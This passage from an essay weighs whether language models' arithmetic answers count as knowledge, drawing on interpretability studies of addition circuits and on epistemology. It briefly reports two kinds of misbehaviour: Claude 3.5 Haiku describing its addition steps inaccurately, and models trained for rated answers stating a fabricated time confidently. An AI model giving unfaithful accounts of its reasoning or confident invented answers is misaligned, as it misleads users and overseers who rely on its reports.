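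If that were all the model did, it would get some sums wrong. In 445 + 355, the tens add up to only 9, but the units add up to 10, and their carry raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds from 7 to 8. A model that looked only one column ahead would write 7 as the first digit of 800. This method gives the right answer only when no carry passes through a column that adds up to 9.

### Adding by rotation

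Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models add using a version of the clock algorithm. In their account, a model represents numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. As a number increases, its point circles the helix's axis while moving steadily along it. Take 36 + 59. On a circle with a period of 10, where every ten numbers make a full turn, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Adding their angles gives position 5, the last digit of 95. On a circle with a period of 100, adding the angles gives 95 itself.

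In three models, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that helices for the two numbers and their sum fitted the activations at the final position well. In some layers, a helix for the sum with nine parameters fitted better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. Activation patching suggested that blocks of units in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and that later blocks convert it into an answer.

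"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" presents the helix for the total as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm, since building that helix is the algorithm's central step. But a good fit between the helix and a model's activations mainly shows how the model represents the total once it has one. Networks trained on modular addition can also place numbers on circles without adding the angles, as they do in the pizza algorithm.

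Feucht and colleagues provide more direct evidence about how one model, Llama-3.1-8B, computes the total. They identified 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's units, and tested them on sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model's accuracy fell from 95 to 24 per cent when they disabled those 28 units, but only to 86 per cent when they disabled all the others in the layer. Most of the new mistakes in the second case involved two large numbers.

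The 28 units form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the group with period 5 must indicate a remainder of 2. Each unit in the group contributes an arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points towards 2 on a circle of five positions. When the model answers questions about time, one unit multiplies two values. The first responds if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second if the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The unit is therefore active when the question asks what time it is six hours after 15:00.

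The groups have the same periods when the question is about months, although a year has 12 months. Llama arranges the months in a circle of 12 at the point where it reads a month's name. But Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find this circle at the final position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the month and the interval in layer 18. Finding a circle in a model's activations is therefore poor evidence that the model calculates with it.

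The researchers also changed the total directly. "Four months after March" has a total of 7 (4 + 3), so the answer is July. If they set the circular features to the values for 6, the model should answer June, and such changes usually moved the answer towards the intended one. But they had to make the features ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer. Oddly, Llama couldn't reliably do modular arithmetic when the question stated the modulus as 7, 12 or 24, even though it answered most questions about weekdays, months and hours correctly.

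This account may not extend to every model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used interchange interventions to find the directions in a model's activations that determine its answers to sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions that best matched the circles accounted for 84 per cent of the interventions' effect. In Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that handles both text and images, the best-matching directions accounted for only 23 per cent. The Gemma result comes from layer 43 of 48, so circles could matter more in earlier layers.

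### Whether the accounts conflict

The results of these papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A circle with a period of 2 shows whether a total is odd or even, and a circle with a period of 5 shows its remainder after division by 5. Together they determine the last digit, since an odd multiple of 5, such as 95, must end in 5. A circle with a period of 100 distinguishes all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that a slightly inaccurate model could use it only for a rough total. A model that combined these circles might therefore seem to have one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size, as Haiku does.

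Individually, the 28 units in Llama would also look like heuristics. Two of them respond to whether the total is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only these two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer. A unit that favours even answers is a partial rule that can't add numbers by itself, but it helps the group distinguish 94 from 95.

Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. In a small exploratory study, they found that a unit for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the circuit for the hundreds digit, and a unit for even answers belonged to the circuit for the units digit. Their suggestion seems plausible for heuristics about ranges and remainders, but they examined only the 20 highest-scoring units per circuit in each layer.

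The choice of layers may also explain part of the difference. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from Llama 3 8B's activations from layer 16 onwards, and they analysed units in every layer from there on. Some of those units may find the total, while others may help turn a total the model has already found into the right symbol. A rule that favours 150 to 180 when the answer is in that range depends on information about the answer's size.

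The two accounts imply different results for some interventions. Suppose a model is computing a sum of 578, and we replace the final 8 with a 2 from another sum. If the model handles each column separately, it should answer 572. If it picks the number ending in 2 that is closest to a rough total of 578, it should answer 582. Baeumel and colleagues found that answers like 572 were more common in Llama 3 8B, but their average doesn't show which method the model uses, because it includes pairs for which both methods give the same answer. For example, both would turn 576 into 572. A better test would look separately at the pairs for which the methods give different answers.

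Whether a model uses heuristics or an algorithm thus depends partly on the level of description and partly on whether the partial rules work together in the same way for every sum in a range. If they do, we can describe the group as a step in an algorithm, even if each unit follows only a crude rule. If different sums depend on unrelated collections of rules, calling them an algorithm adds nothing. The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the rules are organised to some extent, at least for numbers up to 100. But accuracy was still 24 per cent without the 28 units, and the study by Nikankin and colleagues covered numbers ten times as large, so the organised part may not account for everything they found.

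### Symbols, words and pictures

A general method for adding should work however someone phrases the question, but a language model's accuracy in arithmetic can vary with the format. Llama 3 8B correctly answers 97 per cent of a set of multiplications written in Python, 75 per cent when they are written in plain symbols, and 65 per cent when they are word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) report these figures in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* and ask whether the model uses the same neurons for all three formats.

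They studied three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, on numbers from 0 to 999. For each format, they ranked the units in the later layers by their effect on the answer and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 of these shared units per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance when they replaced the other units in those layers with their averages.

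Naganna and colleagues next took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 units per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of randomly chosen units corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that the failures come from how active its units are.

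The experiment supports the second conclusion less strongly than the figure of 97 per cent suggests. The successful run used the same numbers, so its activations already contained the right answer. In the 8-billion-weight model, most of the heuristics that these units matched in addition problems concerned the result, such as its digits, its remainder or its range. Copying the units may only have supplied the answer to a model that had made an earlier mistake, perhaps in working out which numbers to add.

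The results support the idea that the formats share many units, but the shared units didn't always do the same thing in each format. For addition, only 53.9 per cent of them matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and for subtraction only 23.5 per cent did. Partial agreement was much more common, since a unit can match several types at once.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared whole circuits in five open models (three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B). The arithmetic questions combined three small numbers, as in 2 × 1 + 3. The circuits for questions in digits and in number words were fairly similar, and each worked reasonably well for the other format. The circuit for only spelling out an expression in words was rather different from the circuit for calculating the answer. This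 suggests the circuit depends more on the task than on the symbols in the question.

The arithmetic circuits had little in common with those for grammar and word meaning. Finding which part of an expression to calculate first is similar to finding the main word of a phrase, but neither task's circuit worked for the other. The circuit for deciding what to calculate first also didn't work well for the calculation itself. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not work out expressions step by step as people do.

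They conclude that there is no clear evidence of a shared circuit for basic language and arithmetic, which is weaker than saying that the two are separate. In Llama, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate its value reasonably well. They used one method to find the circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different searches can select different connections for the same mechanism, so a small overlap between circuits doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ.

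Juan and colleagues studied a related question in Gemma 4 12B, which can read 17 + 35 as text or from a picture and can also reach 52 by subtracting 39 from 91. All the numbers and answers were between 0 and 99. In each of the four conditions, they searched for 22 coordinates in layer 43 that determined the answer. Swapping these coordinates between two problems produced the intended answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

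The coordinates for text and pictures differed. Coordinates found with one format had only 53 per cent of the normal effect when the researchers used them for the same operation in the other format. Rotating and rescaling them raised the figure to 91 per cent. The model therefore arranges its numerical results in a similar pattern for text and pictures, but places that pattern differently in its activations.

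Thirteen of the 22 coordinates had almost no direct effect on the digit the model was about to write. To test their role, Juan and colleagues took two possible answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only those thirteen coordinates. The model still wrote 5 first, but in 77.6 per cent of cases its second digit came from the other answer. So the model must often represent the complete answer before it writes the first digit. Juan and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Ministral-3-14B and found the same pattern.

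This experiment shows how the models store a result, but little about how they reach it. The same pattern appeared when Gemma only had to repeat a number. The models could calculate 52 in any of several ways, or use different methods for text and pictures, and still have a shared representation of it.

### The domain of correct answers

To apply the algorithm condition to these models, we have to say for which sums their method is correct. Researchers often study only questions that the model answered correctly, so their experiments can't help with this. Studying those questions is a sensible way to find out how a model succeeds, but the condition would be trivial if we included only them in the domain.

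If we choose the domain in advance, the models don't always meet the condition even for small numbers. Llama-3.1-8B got about 5 per cent of sums wrong in the experiments with numbers from 1 to 100. It might still run a correct algorithm that other parts of the model sometimes disrupt, as when it finds the right total for a question about months but names the wrong month. To defend this description for ordinary sums, we would need to find the right total inside the model when its answer is wrong.

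In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested Gemma-2-2b on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, with 1,000 sums for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. Gemma tended to do better when the longer number came first, and for some lengths its accuracy changed by more than 20 per cent when the numbers switched places. A correct algorithm for addition gives the same result in either order. Accuracy also fell steeply between some neighbouring lengths, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

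Sun then measured how much each connection in the model mattered for each combination of lengths. The combinations formed about five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. The number of families depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same, and ranges from one under a looser standard to 64 under the strictest. The differences in accuracy are therefore better evidence against a single general method than the number of families, though together they suggest that the model processes some kinds of sum differently.

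Most of the models in these studies are open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, because researchers need access to a model's activations to intervene on them. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which its own developer studied. Several of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and even Gemma 4 12B is small compared with the largest commercial models of 2026. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that the mechanism they found exists outside Llama-3.1-8B, and the different result for Gemma 4 supports that caution.

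Most of the experiments also made the models answer immediately. Juan and colleagues, for example, switched off Gemma's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps. A model that writes out each column and carry, and then reads them back, could follow the school method for much longer numbers. It would still need its internal circuits to add each column, but a column has only two digits and a possible carry, so there are only 200 possible cases.

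## Whether a correct algorithm can replace the truth-maker

To add long numbers in columns, a model has to get only 200 cases right, and we can prove that the school method combines them correctly. Suppose a model follows this method and answers 85 when we ask for 47 + 38. The fact that 47 + 38 = 85 caused nothing in the calculation, so the answer fails the causal condition. Under the algorithm condition, this doesn't matter, because the model reached its answer by running an algorithm that is correct for a domain containing the question. No philosopher seems to have defended the algorithm condition in exactly this form, so we have to draw the arguments for and against it from work on related questions.

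### What the condition requires

The condition makes four demands:

1. The procedure returns the right value for every question in a domain that we state in advance.
2. The network implements the procedure under a restricted alignment map, such as a linear one.
3. The procedure produced this particular answer.
4. The network's inputs and outputs stand for the numbers that the question is about.

The condition would exclude hardly any correct answers if we could choose the domain afterwards or use any map. Geiger and colleagues give another reason to restrict the map, which is that what an internal state represents depends partly on which algorithm it belongs to. A map that allows too many algorithms therefore also allows too many claims about what the network represents.

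Even a restricted map may allow several descriptions of the same network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can study an organ, its cells or the molecules in those cells, and no one level is more real a mechanism than the others. Similarly, we might truly describe a network as finding the last digit of a sum and, in more detail, as adding up arrows on a circle. Having both descriptions is harmless if the detailed one explains how the network does what the other describes, but it is a problem if they imply different answers for some inputs, as addition and quus do.

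A network can also contain a correct procedure without relying on it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes research on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, which found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly but also found that other circuits, which respond to the content, often overrode it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit. When the logical circuit and the others support the same answer, it is hard to tell which produced it. The same difficulty arises halfway through training on modular addition, when a network has memorised a sum and can also calculate it. We could require that the correct procedure was active and would have been enough by itself, though this would be a decision about how to apply the condition rather than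 an experimental result.

The requirement that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers matters because, without it, every network would run a correct algorithm for something. For example, a network that returns "8" for "3 + 4" would be right if "8" stood for 7.

Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, which is what it represents. Philosophers disagree about what gives a vehicle its content, and modular addition shows that getting the sums right is not enough to determine it. Modulo 5, a network correctly returns 2 for 3 + 4. Suppose each symbol instead stands for the remainder when twice its usual number is divided by 5. Then "3" stands for 1, "4" stands for 3 and "2" stands for 4, so the same answer means 1 + 3 = 4, which is also correct. Every other sum comes out right too. With 113 symbols there are 112 such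 interpretations, one for each multiplier from 1 to 112, and a network that adds perfectly is equally correct under all of them.

The researchers' labels settle which interpretation they intend. A language model also processes numerals in sentences about three apples or seven days, which connects the numerals with things people count. In both cases, we need facts from outside the arithmetic circuit to identify which proposition an answer expresses, and so which truth-maker the algorithm is supposed to replace.

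### Errors that cancel

When someone looks out of the window and sees rain, the rain makes their belief that it is raining more than a lucky guess, and it also explains why the belief agrees with the weather. An algorithm might be able to do one of these things without the other, so it is best to consider them separately.

Suppose a pupil adds 47 and 38 in columns. She adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5 and forgets to carry the 1. She then adds 4 and 3, gets 8 by mistake, and writes down 85. Her errors cancel, so her answer is right, but she doesn't seem to know that 47 + 38 = 85.

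If she normally adds correctly and just made two slips, the algorithm condition gives the right result. She has a correct method, and over many sums her answers would match addition very well, but that method didn't produce this answer. A condition based only on her general record would not exclude this case. A safety condition probably would, since after forgetting the carry she could easily have added 4 and 3 correctly and written 75.

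The case is harder if both errors are habits. The pupil then follows a definite procedure, which gets about 55 per cent of sums of two-digit numbers right. It is always right for the 45 sums like this one, in which the first number is in the forties, the second is in the thirties, and the last digits add up to 10 or more. If we had picked only those sums as the domain, her procedure would count as a correct algorithm. We have to choose a wider domain, and the most natural reason is that she was trying to add two-digit numbers and might have been given any of them.

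We could find errors like these inside a network without waiting for a wrong answer. Suppose the base is 47 + 38 and the source is 47 + 31 = 78, which has no carry. If the network uses the column method, replacing its carry with the source's should change its answer from 85 to 75. If it had already dropped the carry, it would still return 85 after the swap. We would first have to find the activations that represent the carry, which Baeumel and colleagues did not manage to do in Llama 3 8B.

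Two errors can cancel reliably rather than by luck. A network might never carry, but make the tens one too large whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. Its "errors" cancel in every sum because it is really carrying in an unusual way. Some networks that use the pizza algorithm work a little like this, since each circle fails on certain pairs of numbers and the other circles make up for it. To decide whether an answer is lucky, we therefore have to ask whether the whole procedure guarantees the right result, because a single step that seems wrong doesn't settle the question.

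The algorithm condition improves here on the accounts that vary the question. To apply those accounts, we need to know which other beliefs come from the same method, and it is hard to describe the method without relying on a judgement about luck. With an algorithm, we can start by saying that two answers come from the same method if the same steps lead to both, and intervention experiments can provide evidence of that. We still have to judge how wide the domain should be, but the condition can exclude luck about as well as rival accounts do, and in the case of the two slips it also shows what went wrong.

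### Why the answer and the fact agree

If a network runs the clock algorithm, we can explain why its answer to 3 + 4 modulo 5 is correct. The network turns the two numbers into angles and adds them, and the proof about cosines shows that only the right answer can get the highest score. The same explanation works for every other sum in the domain, and it doesn't mention any effect of the numbers on the network.

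*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) describes a difficulty for explanations of this kind. Under the definition it discusses, an explanation should tell someone a fact they didn't already know. The definition represents what a person knows by a set of causal models, each with a probability, and the person knows a fact if it has a probability of 1. Mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so everyone counts as knowing them already, and they can't be part of an explanation. The paper treats this as a problem to solve, because it is hard to see how we could explain a mathematical statement without using mathematics. The trouble seems to lie in the definition, since a person can know exactly what the network's weights are and still learn from the proof why the highest score always goes to the right answer.

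We can also ask whether the fact that 3 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2 explains anything about the network. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of a *program explanation* suggests how it might. Suppose a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass, and the temperature doesn't give it an extra push. But at that temperature, some molecules or other were almost bound to hit the glass hard enough to break it. The temperature explains the crack by ensuring that there would be a cause of the right kind. We can also learn from the temperature, but not from the paths of the actual molecules, that the flask would have cracked even if those molecules had been somewhere else.

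Two networks that use different frequencies can both return 17 for 50 + 80 modulo 113. Different activations cause the answer in each. Listing those activations explains each answer separately but misses what the networks have in common, that both calculate the remainder and the remainder is 17. If a network runs a correct algorithm, the fact that the remainder is 17 ensures that the network will return 17, whichever activations it uses.

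Philosophers who discuss mathematical explanations of physical events make similar claims. In Marc Lange's example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by 3, although this fact has no causal effect on her or the strawberries.

Program explanation also avoids the fault in Steiner's proposal, under which arithmetic helps to explain every belief because all science uses arithmetic. The fact that 17 × 24 = 408 doesn't ensure that a calculator jammed at 408 will display 408, because it would display 408 whatever the pupil entered. The fact explains the answer only when the answer depends on the question in the right way.

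Critics of program explanation mostly attack a stronger claim, that properties such as temperature or being in pain are causally relevant to what happens even though only something more basic causes it. Their objections matter a great deal in the philosophy of mind but less here, because the algorithm condition doesn't need facts about numbers to be causally relevant.

A better objection is that the algorithm fully explains the answer, and the fact about 17 merely summarizes what we expect from the algorithm. The water could have been cooler, and the flask would then have stayed whole, but the remainder could not have been 18. Geiger and colleagues hold that explanation involves answering questions about what would have happened if something had been different. We can say what the network would have returned for 50 + 81, or with other activations, but we can't vary the fact that 50 + 80 leaves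 17 and keep the question the same. So the fact explains the answer only as part of a pattern that covers other sums. This falls short of the causal theory, in which a particular shower of rain explains a particular belief.

### Who established that the algorithm is correct

A sceptic can also say that we have only moved the problem. We explain the network's success by a proof that the clock algorithm is correct. The proof relies on facts about primes and cosines, and the mathematicians who accept it have beliefs about abstract objects. We can then ask, as Field does, why the mathematicians' beliefs agree with the facts.

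Part of the reply is that an algorithm can be correct without anyone knowing that it is. The clock algorithm would have given the right answers even if no one had ever proved anything about it, so the network's success doesn't depend on what mathematicians believe. We need the proof to explain that success but, as Linnebo points out, such an explanation can use mathematics.

Explaining the answers by the algorithm is also useful, even if something remains unexplained. With the algorithm, a few principles of arithmetic and geometry explain why the answers agree with the facts for all 12,769 sums modulo 113, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

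An algorithm for addition explains why particular answers agree with particular facts, given the principles, but it can't explain why we accept true principles and not false ones. A machine could derive consequences from false axioms by equally valid steps. Anyone who was troubled by Field's challenge to the axioms should therefore still be troubled by it.

There is also a causal explanation for why the network runs a correct algorithm. Training moved its answers towards the right ones, which presumably came from an ordinary computer program for modular addition that somebody could write because they knew how to add. A language model learns from text that contains many correct sums, most of them worked out by people or calculators. In both cases one correct procedure helped to cause another. This resembles Goldman's account of testimony, except that the causal chain begins with somebody's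 correct calculation and no number is among the causes.

### Correct algorithms that may not give knowledge

A correct algorithm could lack such a history. Linnebo's Swamp Calculator runs a good program by pure chance, and we can imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to add perfectly. *Mechanistic Indicators* discusses a view that might exclude this network. On this view, an internal state represents something because a history of selection gave it the function of doing so. Training is a kind of selection, since it keeps the weights that lead to good answers. An untrained network has no such history, so its states would represent nothing and it would fail the requirement that its inputs and outputs stand for numbers.

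This seems to exclude the network for the wrong reason. People could start using it as a calculator and treating its outputs as numbers. It would then meet all four demands, but its ability to add correctly would be just as accidental as before. Yet if its users had checked it for years, hardly anyone would refuse to rely on it because of how it began. An accidental origin doesn't explain why the network has a correct algorithm, but it doesn't make the individual answers lucky either, because the algorithm would have got the other sums right too.

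Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp raises a different worry. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He has no idea where these thoughts come from and has never compared them with a thermometer. One day he thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer concludes that he doesn't know this, because he has no reason to believe the thought is true.

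In an arithmetical version of the case, Truetemp's device adds numbers of up to six digits by the column method. He reads "4,817 + 2,956", the number 7,773 comes into his head, and he believes it is the sum. The procedure is correct for a clear domain, the device runs it, it produced this answer, and the numerals have their usual meanings. If Lehrer is right, Truetemp meets the algorithm condition but still lacks knowledge.

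The causal condition has much the same problem with the original story, since the temperature does cause Truetemp's belief. Both conditions were meant to explain what justified beliefs lack when they are true by luck, and neither has to replace justification. We could therefore say that a person knows the answer to a sum if they are justified in believing it and it came from a correct algorithm. Truetemp doesn't meet this standard because his belief isn't justified.

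This reply limits what experiments on networks can show. The experiments reveal which steps lead to an answer, but not whether the network has any reason to trust those steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 didn't even match the steps it used. If justification requires a reason to trust the steps, no discovery about an addition circuit can show that a network knows a sum. Reliabilists would reject the requirement, and would point out that small children know what they see without having any view about their eyes. Still, Truetemp's position would improve in some way if he checked twenty of his sums on paper, even though the device would not change. That is hard to explain if only the algorithm matters.

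### Knowledge without a general procedure

A child who has memorised the times tables meets the condition if we count her table as an algorithm. But then the condition is too weak. Suppose a machine prints a table of products by choosing the entries at random, and they all happen to be correct. Someone who looks up 7 × 8 in this table gets the right answer from a procedure that is correct throughout its domain, yet seems as lucky as the man who consults a stopped clock at the right moment.

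If we don't count tables as algorithms, the condition excludes the child, who does know the answer. A better repair is to allow knowledge to be passed on. An answer could meet the condition if a correct algorithm produced it, or if it was copied reliably from another answer that meets it. The child then passes, because the child's table came from a teacher, and the teacher's from somebody who multiplied. The reader of the random table fails. A network that has memorised its training sums also passes, as long as its training answers were calculated properly.

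However, this version of the condition depends on history. An experimenter who examined the child's memory and the random table would find the same 56 stored in the same way. Interventions on a network can show that it is retrieving a stored answer rather than calculating it, but we would have to check the training data to find out whether that answer came from a good source.

The condition may also be too strict about errors. Suppose a model writes the first digit of a sum before the others and looks only two columns ahead for carries. For two four-digit numbers, it goes wrong only if the hundreds add up to 9, the tens add up to 9 and the units carry. If the digits are random, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.45 per cent. The model would write 7 as the first digit of 4,445 + 3,555, which is 8,000, but it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

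This method is a heuristic over the whole range, but it is provably correct whenever that run of nines and a carry doesn't occur. The hundreds in 2,314 + 5,263 add up to only 5, so if we are willing to credit the model with knowledge at all, there seems to be no reason to deny that it knows the answer when it returns 7,577. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown because they can reveal which algorithm a model uses. Here, a pattern of breakdown would also show where the algorithm is correct.

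Suppose that a large collection of heuristics gives the right answer for 99 per cent of the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, and that its 10,000 errors follow no pattern. No proof covers all the successes except one that lists them. But people misremember names and misread signs, perhaps more than 1 per cent of the time, and we still say that they know many names and can read signs. Requiring a network to get every sum right would hold it to a stricter standard than we apply to people.

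It doesn't help much to lower the standard to 99 per cent. If someone holds one of a hundred lottery tickets, only one of which wins, and believes that his ticket has lost, he has a 99 per cent chance of being right. But he doesn't know that it has lost before he hears the result. Whether a right answer is knowledge seems to depend on how the errors are related to the right answers. If separate faults cause the errors and the steps behind a right answer are sound, the answer can be knowledge even though the network sometimes fails. If the right answers and the errors come from the same guesswork, the right answers are only good guesses, however high the score. We can't tell from a percentage which of these is the case, and no study has yet shown it for ordinary addition in a large model.

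### Formal proof

There is another way to protect an arithmetical belief from luck, which doesn't require us to know how anyone arrived at it. We can prove it. In one standard system, S(b) means the next number after b, and two rules define addition:

a + 0 = a
a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Since 4 is S(3), the second rule turns 3 + 4 into S(3 + 3). Using it three more times gives S(S(S(S(3 + 0)))), and the first rule turns 3 + 0 into 3. The fourth number after 3 is 7, so 3 + 4 = 7. A simple program can check every line of such a proof without being able to find one.

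Models now write proofs that computers can check. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean.

A checked proof excludes luck in a different way from a correct algorithm. Even if a model found the proof by a method nobody understands, or by trying millions of steps at random, someone can rely on the check because the checker would have rejected the proof if any step had been wrong. A proof also avoids a problem with applying the algorithm condition to a belief in Fermat's Last Theorem, where it is hard to say which other questions are relevant, because we don't need to consider other questions when we have a proof of the theorem.

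Proof is no better than an algorithm at explaining why the axioms are true. It also raises again the question of what the symbols mean. If we define the plus sign to stand for quus, a checker will accept a proof that 68 + 57 = 5. The proof is valid, but it isn't about addition. When a model offers a checked proof of an important theorem, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem.

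Even if the formal statement is the right one and the checker accepts the proof, the model and the reader may not both know the theorem. A reader who runs the checker and has good reason to trust it can know that the theorem is true, even if she can't follow the argument. A reader who only hears that the proof passed can know it by testimony, as a pupil knows what a reliable teacher has told him. A reader who has never heard of Lean and believes whatever appears next to a green tick is closer to Truetemp.

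If the model received the checker's verdict and kept the claim because of it, the check helps to explain the model's answer just as it helps to explain the reader's belief. If someone checked the proof only after the model had finished, the check does not help to explain the model's answer, and the reader could know the theorem even if the model did not. Whether the model knew it then depends on how it produced the proof, so we again need the algorithm condition or something like it.

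*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that people who rely on a model without any proof may have only statistical evidence, even if they are justified in trusting it and usually right. This is because the model may be very accurate as a result of picking up on the wrong features of its data, and so not be connected with the truth in the right way. The calculator that calls every number not prime is an extreme example. On this account, a user can benefit from evidence about the algorithm even when the model's record is excellent.

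*Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) grants knowledge more readily. It claims that a system built on automated reasoning can have knowledge in the traditional sense of justified true belief, and it deals with Gettier's cases by accepting that Smith does know the proposition about Jones and Brown. It assigns his knowledge a strength on a five-level scale from more likely than not to certain. This scale helps distinguish a proof from a rough estimate, but it doesn't distinguish Sam, whose calculator calls every number prime, from someone with a working calculator. Their evidence is equally strong, so the luck in Sam's correct answers seems to be something other than weak evidence.

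### Tacit knowledge and understanding in models

Philosophers who study the internal workings of language models have mostly asked about states that are weaker than knowledge in the traditional sense, or different from it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have what Martin Davies called tacit knowledge, which he placed between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up when needed. It merely conforms to the rule if its answers happen to fit. It has tacit knowledge if the answers that fall under the rule have a common cause inside the system, such as a single mechanism that helps produce all of them.

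A network that has memorised every pair of inputs and outputs only conforms to the rule. We can tell the difference by intervening. Changing a shared mechanism should change all the answers that depend on it, whereas changing one memorised pair affects only that pair. The 28 units that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama look like a reasonable candidate for a shared addition mechanism, since they contribute to answers about months and hours as well as to ordinary sums.

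Davies thought that neural networks of the usual kind could not have tacit knowledge. He required inputs with the same meaning to share some property that sends them to the same mechanism, but in a network the word "coffee" may produce different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models give words with similar meanings similar embeddings, and that this may be enough. Her main evidence comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to differently worded questions about the tower, which suggests that one mechanism produced all the answers.

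That experiment also shows that tacit knowledge doesn't require correct answers. After the alteration, the model's answers about the tower still seem to have a common cause, but they are false. A network could have the same kind of shared mechanism for quus. The algorithm condition adds that the rule must be correct and that the mechanism must have produced the answer in question. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. She acknowledges that some philosophers don't think it should be called knowledge, partly because a system can have it without having the concepts needed to state the rule.

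*Mechanistic Indicators* makes the bolder claim that the network trained on modular addition has the highest of three kinds of understanding. The three kinds are having concepts, connecting them into facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. The paper puts it in the third category because the network replaced thousands of memorised sums with a compact circuit that also gets new sums right. The circuit depends on true statements of trigonometry. According to the paper, the circuit also meets several criteria connected with justification, since it applies widely, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay favoured it for its simplicity.

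These are good reasons to say that the circuit captures a principle, but weaker reasons to say that the network is justified in its answers. An implanted device could be just as general, consistent and simple without making Truetemp any more justified in his beliefs about the temperature. The paper's account of the circuit is also based on the clock algorithm, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute, but its main point would still hold if the network used another general method.

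The paper is more cautious about large language models. Their circuits are a "motley mix" of general methods, memorised answers and crude shortcuts, and we can't tell from a model's good record which of these produced a given answer. The paper concludes that we shouldn't trust such models the way we trust someone who relies on a few unifying principles. It also partly accepts the criticism, made by Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet and others, that models rely on heuristics or stored templates. A circuit that formed in training doesn't adapt when the model is given a new kind of problem. But the paper argues that a fixed procedure can still be a form of understanding if it captures the structure of the task.

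How much of this counts as knowledge depends on the definition, and there is no agreed definition. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, 2024) reports a survey of 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions of knowledge they prefer and whether language models can know anything. The paper also proposes different tests for different definitions, which is sensible because a model could pass a test for reliable true answers and fail one for justification.

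DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that language models know things as people do, on the grounds that they lack beliefs, intentions and awareness of what they represent. The paper asserts this without examining any circuits, so it gives readers persuaded by the experiments little reason to change their minds. Its argument about training is more substantial. Developers adjust models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance. In one of the paper's examples, a model with no access to a clock gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. Even if that had been correct, nobody would say that the model knew the time.

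A model asked for the time has a serious problem, because it has no connection with the fact that would make its answer true. A sum is different, because the question "What is 47 + 38?" contains everything needed to answer it except a method of adding. A model that answers 85 might still be guessing or repeating what it has read, and training that rewards confidence might make it answer just as firmly when it has no working method. But a model that runs a correct algorithm isn't missing any information about the world that a person would use to work out the sum on paper.
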